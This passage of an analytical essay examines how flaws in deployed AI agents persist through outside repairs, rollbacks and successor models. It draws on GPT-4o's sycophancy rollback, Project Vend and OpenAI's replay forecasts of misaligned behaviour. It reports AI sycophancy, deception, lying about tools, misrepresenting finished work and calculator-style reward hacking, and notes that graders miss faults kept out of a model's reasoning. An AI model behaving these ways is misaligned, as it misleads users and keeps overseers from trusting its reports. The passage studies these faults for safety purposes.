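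Some researchers want deployed systems to learn continuously. *Position* (2026) argues that if an agent still receives a reward signal after deployment, leaving people to decide when to update it wastes performance indefinitely. Others have tried intermediate speeds. Aigazine described a weekly cycle of release, feedback, learning and testing for Musk's Grok 4.20.

According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), however, each update to a model's weights requires training infrastructure, risks making the model forget what it knew, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety tests. The paper's own agent leaves its weights unchanged and learns by storing lessons from past tasks. When told only whether it had got each task right or wrong, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as a version that looked things up in documents. When it also received corrections, it succeeded 2.6 times as often, and it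 solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the simpler version never solved. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use stored experience, so future systems may combine the two methods.

Stored experience of this kind would be another outside repair for the shopping agent, because its preference for C over A would stay in the weights.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

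The fastest repair is sometimes to bring back the previous model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
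| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is behaving badly, and late that night changes its standing instructions |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The first repair came a little over three days after the release began, and the rollback was complete after about five days. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so waiting for the next one could easily have taken two months.

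As with Composer, a reward based on users' reactions was part of the problem. The update had added one that used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In A/B tests, users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response instead. This is a reason to be cautious about Cursor's A/B results too, although code that stays in a project is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up.

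A rollback helps only if the fault is new. If the previous shopping agent also preferred C to A, bringing it back would change nothing for the laptop seller. A rollback also doesn't train the model, so OpenAI planned changes to its training process and added tests for flattery to its pre-release checks.

### The shop that stopped losing money

Project Vend is a better test of outside repairs, because people kept trying to take advantage of the model. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. They nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius and told it to make a profit.

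Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave some goods away. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal objects too. Claudius quoted prices for these without research and sold some at a loss. It also missed chances to make money, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

One employee questioned a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The reversal resembles the shopping agent's inconsistency. Claudius ranked profit above discounts when somebody raised the subject in general, and discounts above profit when a customer asked for one. (One could say that it simply preferred pleasing whoever was talking to it, which would be consistent, if useless in a shopkeeper.)

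Anthropic first suggested better instructions and tools as remedies. It mentioned reinforcement learning, which would reward sound business decisions, only as a longer-term possibility.

The second phase, covered in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But several things had changed:

- **Model:** Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7.
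- **Tools:** Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, use a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
- **Procedures:** Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request for a new product.
- **Management:** A second agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive.
- **Customers:** Employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

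It isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic reports no trial of the new models with the old tools, or of the old model with the new ones, and it kept changing the setup as it went along. In explaining what worked, Anthropic gives more credit to changes outside the models. It counts the compulsory checks among the most effective measures, says the research tools helped a lot, and credits better instructions with reducing unwise discounts. It doesn't mention the newer models there, although they may well have been better at carrying out the checks.

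Training on the shop's own losses can be ruled out, because Anthropic had not trained any model to be a shopkeeper or added new defences against manipulation.

Cash was a poor safeguard. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but that was only roughly one in nine. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

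Anthropic found the same eagerness to please as in the first phase, and employees found other ways to exploit it. Some tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Another persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. Claudius and Cash were also ready to agree to a contract that set a price for January onions, until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems come from training the models to be helpful.

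### How a repair removes the evidence

Project Vend shows that a shop can stop losing money while its model keeps the tendency that caused the losses. Once the losses stop, a developer no longer has them as a reason to retrain the model.

Suppose an outside repair blocks a share *m* of the exploitations that the model would otherwise have suffered. Then

share of exploitations that still produce losses to learn from ≤ 1 − *m*

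Seymour Cash, with an *m* of about 0.11 for the requests it handled, left plenty of evidence, but a good filter leaves very little. If a filter blocks 95% of the laptop trades, collecting any given number of cases takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 times as long. In the earlier example, a review of 700,000 ChatGPT replies would contain 1.5 bad swaps on average and have a 78% chance of containing at least one. The filter would lower that chance to 7%.

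The developer also has even less reason to spend a week of an engineer's time on retraining, because the seller's income falls from $30,000 a day to $1,500. A stopgap like OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins can easily become permanent if it works.

Different repairs leave different evidence. The table assumes that the agent starts with laptop A and the seller offers C, then B, then A, for $1 each.

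| Outside repair | Where the trades end | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction never to take back a laptop it has swapped away | Agent holds B, user is $2 poorer | Two swaps that look like ordinary purchases |
| Filter that cancels such a swap | Agent holds B, user is $2 poorer | The attempted third swap, if the developer keeps a record |
| Limit of $1 on swap payments | Agent holds C, user is $1 poorer | The attempted second payment, if the developer keeps a record |
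| User's confirmation before each payment | Depends on the user | The user's answers, which mark each swap as wanted or unwanted |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Depends on the earlier model's preferences | Nothing new from the withdrawn model |

Confirmations are the most useful of these for later training, because a refusal shows exactly which decision was wrong. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before making purchases or sending emails. But a user who has to approve everything may stop reading the requests, and will then confirm bad swaps along with good ones.

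A filter can make the underlying behaviour worse. Cursor's rule for discarding invalid tool calls acted as a filter between Composer's behaviour and its reward, and it gave the model an incentive to make more invalid calls. The same could happen with a shopping agent that learns from users' reactions if a filter quietly cancels its third swap. The user would be satisfied, so the conversation would get a good score even though the agent tried to buy back laptop A.

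### Training on blocked cases later

A developer can preserve this evidence by recording the blocked cases. If it keeps usable records of a share *r* of them, the share available for training rises from 1 − *m* to (1 − *m*) + *mr*. With *m* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.5, that is an increase from 5% to 52.5%. Keeping usable records of every blocked case raises the share to 100%.

OpenAI already has a process that could use such records. It says it can observe outside attackers' techniques, imitate them, and feed them into the loop that produced the new Atlas checkpoint.

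*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) shows how to learn more from each case. Its agent attempts each task once and gets one piece of feedback from a simulated user. When idle, the agent tries the task again in isolated copies of the saved environment. The system uses the first attempt and its feedback to write a scoring guide, then grades the new attempts against it. One blocked trade could therefore lead to many practice attempts, and the model in training could produce them itself, which would keep the data on-policy.

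This works well for a saved folder of files. A saved shop also needs a simulated seller who can respond when the agent acts differently the second time, and Cursor found that people are much harder to simulate than computers. The scoring guide depends on the original feedback, which doesn't help if the user never noticed the $3. A filter recognizes only the trades somebody designed it to catch. The developer also may not have permission to train on a business customer's records.

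A developer can overcome these problems by writing its own version of the three swaps and checking whether the next model accepts them with the filter and instructions switched off. Finding a reason to do so is harder. OpenAI followed its rollback with new tests and training plans, but that failure was conspicuous and occurred in a product with 500 million weekly users. A $3 swindle that a filter already stops is unlikely to get the same attention.

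### Treating the model and its safeguards as one agent

A second reply is that it may be a mistake to judge the weights alone. The shopping agent that deals with the seller consists of a model, its instructions, its notes, a filter and perhaps a person who approves payments. If that whole system never pays for a complete circuit, the user has little reason to care what the model would do on its own. People judge companies the same way. A company with a careless purchasing clerk can still buy sensibly if a manager has to sign every large order. In Project Vend, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

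This seems right for predicting behaviour, provided the safeguards are always present. The coherence argument is about what a system chooses, whether the choice comes from the weights or from a filter.

But stopping a money pump doesn't automatically make the combined system coherent. The filter in the table cancels the third swap, which leaves the user $2 poorer and the agent with B, even though the agent started with A and prefers it to B. The seller can't run the circuit again, but has still exploited the agent. The $1 limit does better, because it stops the trades at C, which the agent prefers to A even after paying. To prevent the loss in general, the safeguard would need access to the agent's preferences and a record of what the agent has already given up.

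Safeguards are also easier to separate from a model than the preferences in its weights. The shop's filter protects the shop, but other companies may use the same model through an API with different safeguards or none, so the preferences in the weights matter a good deal to them. The shop may also remove the filter after a year without losses, assuming the model no longer needs it. If nobody has trained the model against the swaps by then, the seller can start offering C for A again.

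## What a successor inherits from the model that was exploited

By the time the shop removes its filter, the API may be running a newer model. The seller's circuit of swaps will still work only if that model has the same cycle in its preferences. Likewise, a late penalty for accepting the swaps corrects something only if the model in training already accepts them or would have learned to during the run.

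### Three kinds of succession

A developer can make a successor by training the released model further. It can also go back to the original base model and repeat the later stages of training with new data and rewards, or train a new base model and run the later stages on that.

| What can pass on | Further checkpoint | New version on the same base | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All of them, as a starting point | Those of the base model | None |
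| Training data | Their effects are already in the weights | Base text through the weights, later examples if the developer reuses them | Only what the developer reuses |
| Text written by the old model | If the developer trains on it | If the developer trains on it | If the developer trains on it or collects it from the web |
| Reward definitions, tests and the developer's habits | Usually unchanged | Often reused | Often reused, though new abilities call for new ones |

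Cursor's five-hour updates to Composer are further checkpoints. Each starts with all the weights of the previous one, so a shopping agent updated this way would keep preferring C to A until training changed that preference. A penalty is most likely to work in this case, because the model being trained is nearly identical to the one that lost the money.

When a new version is built on the same base model, whether the flaw returns depends on where it came from. If the agent picked up its rule about battery life from shopping advice in the base model's training text, the cycle will probably come back. If a reward for accepting offers produced the cycle, it will return only if the developer uses that reward again.

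Corrections can disappear in the same way. Suppose the developer trains the last checkpoint to refuse the third swap, then builds the next version from the base model. The refusal was in the abandoned weights, so it survives only if the developer kept the training examples or the changed reward, or has a test whose failure would prompt someone to look for them. Cursor lost its rapid updates to Composer 1.5 in a similar way.

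A new base model doesn't inherit its predecessor's weights, but it can still pick up its flaws. Mentions of goblins spread partly because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples, which can affect a successor with any base. A company's training practices can also carry a flaw over. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper stayed eager to please through two changes of model, and Anthropic suspects that its training for helpfulness is the cause.

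A model's name doesn't reliably show which kind of succession has taken place. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 compares it with the latest versions of earlier models, and warns that the earlier models' scores may differ from their scores at launch.

A penalty can also prevent a flaw that the starting weights lack. Suppose a new base model has no preference cycle, but the developer reuses a reward that would create one. Examples of refused swaps in the same training run might stop the cycle from forming. The developer couldn't tell this from the finished model's behavior, because the model would also refuse the swaps if the reward had never been going to create a cycle. To find out, the developer would have to train a second model without the examples and compare the two, which is expensive for a large model.

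### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Text written by an old model may pass on traits that aren't visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats. They didn't see the effect when the teacher and the student had different base models.

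The developer of the shopping agent might delete every conversation with a bad swap from the old model's transcripts and train the successor on the rest. If the successor has the same base model as the old one, it could in principle still inherit the preference for C over A.

Later work makes this look less likely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open models and varied the training method. Cloud and colleagues had trained their open models with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's *rank* limits how complicated a change it can make. A love of cats passed on best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, and each faded at ranks well above or below its best. A love of dolphins didn't pass on at any rank. When Nief and colleagues trained all the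 weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, learned from its numbers under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. Under that instruction, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. Under the usual instruction, which calls it Qwen, it did so in 0.9%, down from 8.9% before the training.

A developer that trains all the weights, as Cursor does with Composer, probably runs little risk of passing on a trait through lists of numbers. The risk is harder to judge for the largest models, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they used OpenAI's own training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service adjusts the weights. Either way, a simple precaution may help. Nief and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the trait is passed on at the places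 where teacher and student would have chosen different numbers, and that leaving these out of training eliminates the effect.

A preference for cats is also much simpler than a cycle of preferences among three laptops, and nobody has shown that a model can pass on a cycle this way. Plain imitation is the more likely route. The goblins were in the text itself, so a model could pick them up without a hidden channel.

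### Family trees on Hugging Face

Inheritance is easier to observe where developers publish their models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Developers there can label a model with the name of the model it was built from, and the researchers used these labels to draw family trees.

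IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Thirteen of its 18 direct children were compressed copies. The other five had received further training, and only two of those had children of their own. If Granite's weights contained the laptop cycle, every branch would have started with it. IBM could train its next model against the swaps, but that would not change any of the 146 existing descendants.

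Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the labels and descriptions attached to the models. Related models were more alike than random pairs. Two models trained from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so developers must tend to change their models in similar ways. A child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of about 320,000 cases, and its listed task differed in 23%. Licences mostly became more permissive, sometimes against the terms of the original.

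The study didn't test how any model behaves, and a label can change while the weights barely change, so the study can't show how often a weakness passes from a parent model to its child. It does suggest that related models may share flaws for reasons other than descent. For example, two companies could build shopping agents on the same sound base model and end up with the same weakness because both used the same popular tools and data.

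A successor may inherit a weakness without a written warning about it. On average, a parent model's description is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the descendants' descriptions contain a phrase showing that software wrote them. If IBM's page warned about laptop swaps, a successor's page could easily omit the warning even if the successor still made the swaps.

### How much an old mistake should count

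If the developer has good records of the old model's losses, those records are off-policy data for the successor, meaning a different model produced them. Their value depends on how differently the two models behave.

Language models choose with some randomness. Say the old model accepted a particular bad trade with probability 0.2, and the successor, before any training on the case, would accept it with probability 0.01. The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each recorded choice by

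*w* = (probability that the new model makes this choice) ÷ (probability that the old model made it)

For an acceptance, *w* = 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05, so 20 recorded mistakes count as one.

The weights give the right average. In 1,000 recorded offers, the old model accepted about 200 and refused about 800. Each acceptance has a weight of 0.05, so together they count as 10. Each refusal has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.24, so together they count as 990. The weighted record contains 10 acceptances in 1,000 offers, which is what the developer would expect from 1,000 new conversations with the successor.

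The old examples get little weight because the successor has little left to correct. A developer who ignores the weights and penalizes all 200 acceptances at full strength trains hard against something the successor does once in 100 offers, and may also teach it to refuse swaps that users want.

The weights shrink further as sequences get longer. If the same probabilities apply independently to all three swaps in the seller's circuit, the old model completes it once in 125 attempts and the successor once in a million. Each recorded circuit then has a weight of 0.05³, or 1/8,000.

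New flaws cause the opposite problem. Suppose the successor accepts a worthless warranty 30% of the time, and the old model accepted it once in 1,000 offers. Each recorded acceptance then has a weight of 300. A thousand old offers contain one acceptance on average, but there is a 37% chance that they contain none, which would make the successor's estimated acceptance rate zero. Two acceptances would make it 60%. If the old model would never have bought the warranty, its record would contain no acceptances to weight.

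Importance weighting also corrects only for the model's choices. Once the old offers stop working, sellers will make new ones that last year's records don't contain.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer can avoid part of this problem by reusing the old situation but letting the new model make the choice. OpenAI's replay method does this by having the new model write the last reply, so that reply is on-policy and only what comes before it is old.

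Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts chosen because they had caused earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover only forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, so the comparison leaves out lying and other misaligned actions. Over three successions, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

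The gap slightly overstates replay's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had failed the test, so it couldn't detect a change in either direction. With the smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Replay's one miss among the 13 larger changes was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns.

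Still, tests made from old failures can miss new ones. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI reports that deception fell from 11.8% to 5.4% on prompts that had drawn it from earlier models, and from 7.7% to 1.6% in real traffic. A developer that had inherited only those prompts would have seen only improvement, but GPT-5.2 did worse on other tests. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and demanded an answer in a strict format, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, deception rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 put strict instructions such as "Only output an integer" ahead of admitting that the image was missing, and judged some of the coding failures to be good-faith attempts.

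Williams and colleagues also published rates for individual faults, which give a rare view of what one model's successor keeps. These are the eight misaligned actions they tracked, in cases per 100,000 turns:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresents whether it finished the work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
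| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty and misrepresented its work almost exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, but it lied about tools three times as often and asked for needless confirmation less than half as often. An exploiter who relied on one of these habits would have found GPT-5.4 about as easy to exploit as GPT-5.2, much easier, or much harder, depending on the habit.

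The simplest forecast is that the successor will show each kind of misbehaviour at the same rate as its predecessor. Replay came closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer in eight of 11. For the rest, the predecessor's rate was usually closer.

The older conversations were a fairly small source of error. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply both to GPT-5.2's conversations and to its own, and compared the rates. With a perfect test environment, using the older conversations would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. The researchers suspect software that generated replies differently from the live product, and have since fixed it.

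This is encouraging for a developer who wants to reuse the laptop seller's conversations, although the study replayed only one reply at a time. A replay of the third swap starts after the old model has already made two. A successor that would have refused the first swap would never reach the third, so its answer there may not matter. The replay also can't show what the seller would have tried after a refusal.

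Agents are harder to replay because their tools have to respond. In an experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, another model simulated the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of outside services. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. But the original session helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one, so the replay is least realistic where the successor's behavior has changed most.

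There are other reasons for caution. Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The graders relied on the models' written reasoning to recognize some faults, so they would miss a fault that a model had learned to keep out of that reasoning.

### Calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

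Calculator hacking, the last fault in the table, has the longest history. The model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The habit appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI charts the rate without giving the number, but describes it as the highest rate of misaligned behaviour among the forecasts it tested. The rate was therefore above 322 per 100,000 turns, the rate at which GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true. It then fell by at least 96%, to 11.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2, and rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4.

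Calculator hacking shows the difference between a model's past choices and the situations in which it made them. The flaw was new in GPT-5.1, so no penalty for GPT-5's recorded mistakes would have affected it. But when Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reply to GPT-5's conversations, their automated audit detected the flaw, so OpenAI could have found it before release.

Much older conversations work too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that ended in May 2024, about 18 months before GPT-5.1 came out. When GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to them, calculator hacking appeared at roughly its real rate. But across the models tested, the collection's errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely connected with agents, including calculator hacking, as for the others,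 so a shopping agent's developer would want more recent records.

We can't tell from the rates why the habit nearly vanished and then came back. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 against it, or GPT-5.2 may have started from a new base model, as some outside observers suspect from its knowledge of recent events. If OpenAI trained against the habit, the correction seems to have partly worn off by GPT-5.4. If the base model was new, the fall may have had little to do with a penalty, and the remaining cases must have come from reused data or rewards, or from GPT-5.2 learning the habit independently.

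Changes in how the models are used may also explain some of the variation in fault rates. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a fault often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the models' standing instructions make that comparison harder to interpret.

Calculator hacking was forecast to fall to 1.7 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate tripled. A developer who trusted the forecast would have concluded that the behavior was almost gone, and might have dropped the training examples against it just before it increased.

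## What delay does to learning in theory

Losses build up while a correction is delayed, and the correction may no longer be right when it arrives. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied both problems for learners whose feedback comes late or in batches. They usually measure the damage as *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

Take a quieter version of the laptop seller, who runs the $3 circuit 200 times a day. The best fixed choice is to refuse every time, which costs nothing, so the agent's regret grows by $600 a day. The 6.5-month lag in the worked example is about 195 days, so the seller collects

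195 × 200 × $3 = $117,000

With a five-hour loop like Cursor's, the seller would get through about 42 circuits and collect $125.

This calculation assumes that the seller keeps making the same offers at the same rate and that the correction works completely once it arrives, so the cost is proportional to the lag. Most of the theory is about what happens when conditions change, including when the seller changes them on purpose.

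### Stable and changing conditions

Suppose the agent decides each morning whether to accept or refuse swaps that day, and finds out 195 days later how the day went.

Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, studied a learner that finds out, after a fixed and known delay, how every option would have done, including those it didn't take. They made no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so a hostile opponent could be choosing them. The best strategy for the worst case is to divide the days among 196 copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. The first copy handles days 1, 197, 393 and so on. Each copy gets the result of its last choice before it has to choose again, but it learns from only one day in 196.

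If the ordinary algorithm's regret after *n* rounds is at most *f*(*n*), then with a delay of *d* rounds the regret is at most

(*d* + 1) × *f*(*n* ÷ (*d* + 1))

Worst-case regret typically grows as √*n*, and the delay multiplies it by √(*d* + 1), which is 14 for a delay of 195 days. The delayed learner therefore needs 196 times as many days to bring its average daily regret down to a given level. No algorithm can do much better, because an opponent can change conditions only once every 196 days, so that the learner finds out about each change just as the next one happens.

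Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extended this method to delays that vary, and to learners that see only the results of their own choices. They also found that delay does much less harm when the outcomes are random draws from distributions that never change. A result from 195 days ago is then as informative as yesterday's, and

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ*ᵢ* × *Gᵢ*

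where Δ*ᵢ* is how much worse option *i* is than the best option, and *Gᵢ* is the expected value of the largest number of results for that option that the learner is waiting for at once. The agent is never waiting for more than 195 days' results, and each bad day costs $600. So the delay adds at most $117,000, however long the agent goes on shopping. Against a hostile opponent, the extra regret keeps growing.

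Joulani and colleagues summed this up by saying that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems and adds to it in random ones, although they had matching lower bounds only for learners that see every option's result. For learners that see only their own results, *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) later showed that the best achievable worst-case regret grows as √((*K* + *d*)*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *K* is the number of options. At that rate, a 195-day delay with two options multiplies regret by about 10 instead of 14. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) gives a single method that does nearly as well as possible in both adversarial and random problems when the delay is fixed, so the learner doesn't have to know in advance which kind it faces.

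The additive result assumes that delays are independent of outcomes. This is doubtful for swindles, because customers report large losses sooner than small ones. An outcome that is never reported counts as outstanding forever, so if enough small losses go unnoticed, the added term grows without limit.

### A few well-timed updates

A developer that trains a new model every few months gets its feedback in batches, as doctors do in clinical trials. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked how much a learner loses if it can change its behaviour only between batches. They assumed two options, rewards drawn from distributions that never change and rarely produce extreme values, and a total number of trials *T* known in advance. With *M* batches, the learner gets *M* − 1 updates, and its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as

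*T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

They also found a policy that matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Updates | Growth of regret | Value for a million trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *T* | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | *T*^(4/7) | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 3 | *T*^(8/15) | about 1,600 |
| As many as trials | After every trial | *T*^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The first update makes by far the largest difference. Perchet and colleagues' theorem starts at two batches, because with one batch the learner never gets to use what it has learned, and regret grows in proportion to *T*. The last column shows how regret grows but doesn't forecast losses, because it leaves out constants and logarithms, and the proof that the policy achieves the two-batch rate strictly requires more than 13 billion trials. But the policy did well in simulations of realistic size. With normally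 distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, it had lower regret with five batches than a standard algorithm had with about 50. For a trial that measures results after six months, Perchet and colleagues estimated that their batches would take a year and a half, while the standard algorithm could take 28 years.

The policy tries both options equally often in the first batch and drops one as soon as the other is clearly better. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, it picks the one with the better average. The batches have to be the right size. With two batches and a million trials, the first batch should contain roughly 10,000 trials. If the learner splits the trials evenly between the batches instead, it uses 250,000 of them on the worse option before its only update.

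Developers release models at fairly even intervals, which is a poor schedule by this standard. A developer that can do only two retraining runs for a new shopping agent should do the first soon after launch, so that the correction applies for most of the time the agent is in use.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to more than two options, and the number of batches needed still grows extremely slowly with *T*. Perchet and colleagues' formula gives about four batches for a million trials. But this depends on each option's average reward staying the same. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues proved that when a hostile opponent sets the rewards, regret is at least proportional to *T* divided by the number of batches. The learner commits to its choices for a whole batch, so it can't react if the opponent changes the rewards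 partway through. With two options and a million trials, a batched learner needs about 700 batches to do as well as one that updates after every trial, again ignoring constants.

### Sellers that remember

Ordinary regret can also mislead when the opponent reacts to the learner. It compares the agent's choices with the best fixed choice for the offers sellers actually made, but sellers might have made different offers to a different agent.

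Suppose sellers share a list of agents that have paid to go round the circuit, and charge any agent on the list $3 extra for everything. After the shopping agent pays once, sellers overcharge it on every purchase, whatever it does. Its ordinary regret stays close to zero, because no fixed choice would have done better at those prices. But if it had refused from the start, it would have stayed off the list and avoided the extra charge.

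Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that captures this, called *policy regret*:

policy regret = Σ *fₜ*(*a*₁, …, *aₜ*) − min over *y* of Σ *fₜ*(*y*, …, *y*)

Here *fₜ* is the loss in round *t*, which can depend on all the learner's choices up to then. The second sum is what the learner would have lost if it had chosen *y* every time and the opponent had responded to those choices. The shopping agent's policy regret is $3 per purchase. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

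Arora and colleagues used an example much like the sellers' list to prove that for every algorithm, there is some opponent with unlimited memory that makes the algorithm's policy regret grow in proportion to time. Faster retraining wouldn't help, because the first mistake causes the loss.

The outlook is better if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's current choice and its last *m* choices. The learner can then hold each choice for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*, and update once on the average loss for the block. If the original algorithm's regret is at most *R*(*n*), the policy regret is at most

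τ × *R*(*T* ÷ τ) + *Tm* ÷ τ + τ

For a million rounds with losses between 0 and 1, a memory of one round, *R*(*n*) = √*n* and blocks of 100, this comes to 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100. Updating less often is an advantage in this setting because a learner that changes its behaviour every round never finds out how sellers treat an agent that has settled on a policy.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

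Sellers' reactions also affect the data. Each shopping agent influences which offers sellers make, and the developer trains the next agent on the resulting conversations. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining of this kind settles down. At each step, the developer finds the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

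θ*ₜ*₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average loss on data from *D*(θ*ₜ*)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data when that model is in use. The developer hopes to reach a *stable point*, a model that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by a given amount, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least γ. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five retrainings remove at least about 97% of the distance.

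One of their counterexamples translates easily to the shopping agent. Let θ be the agent's suspicion of swap offers, from 0 to 1. If θ is at least 1/2, swindlers stay away and every offer is honest. If it is lower, every offer is a swindle. A developer who starts with a suspicious agent sees only honest offers in the data, so minimizing squared error makes the next agent completely trusting. The swindlers come back, and the agent after that is completely suspicious. This cycle repeats forever, and the developer never tries the best setting, 1/2. Each model fits its training data perfectly but is completely wrong about the offers it receives.

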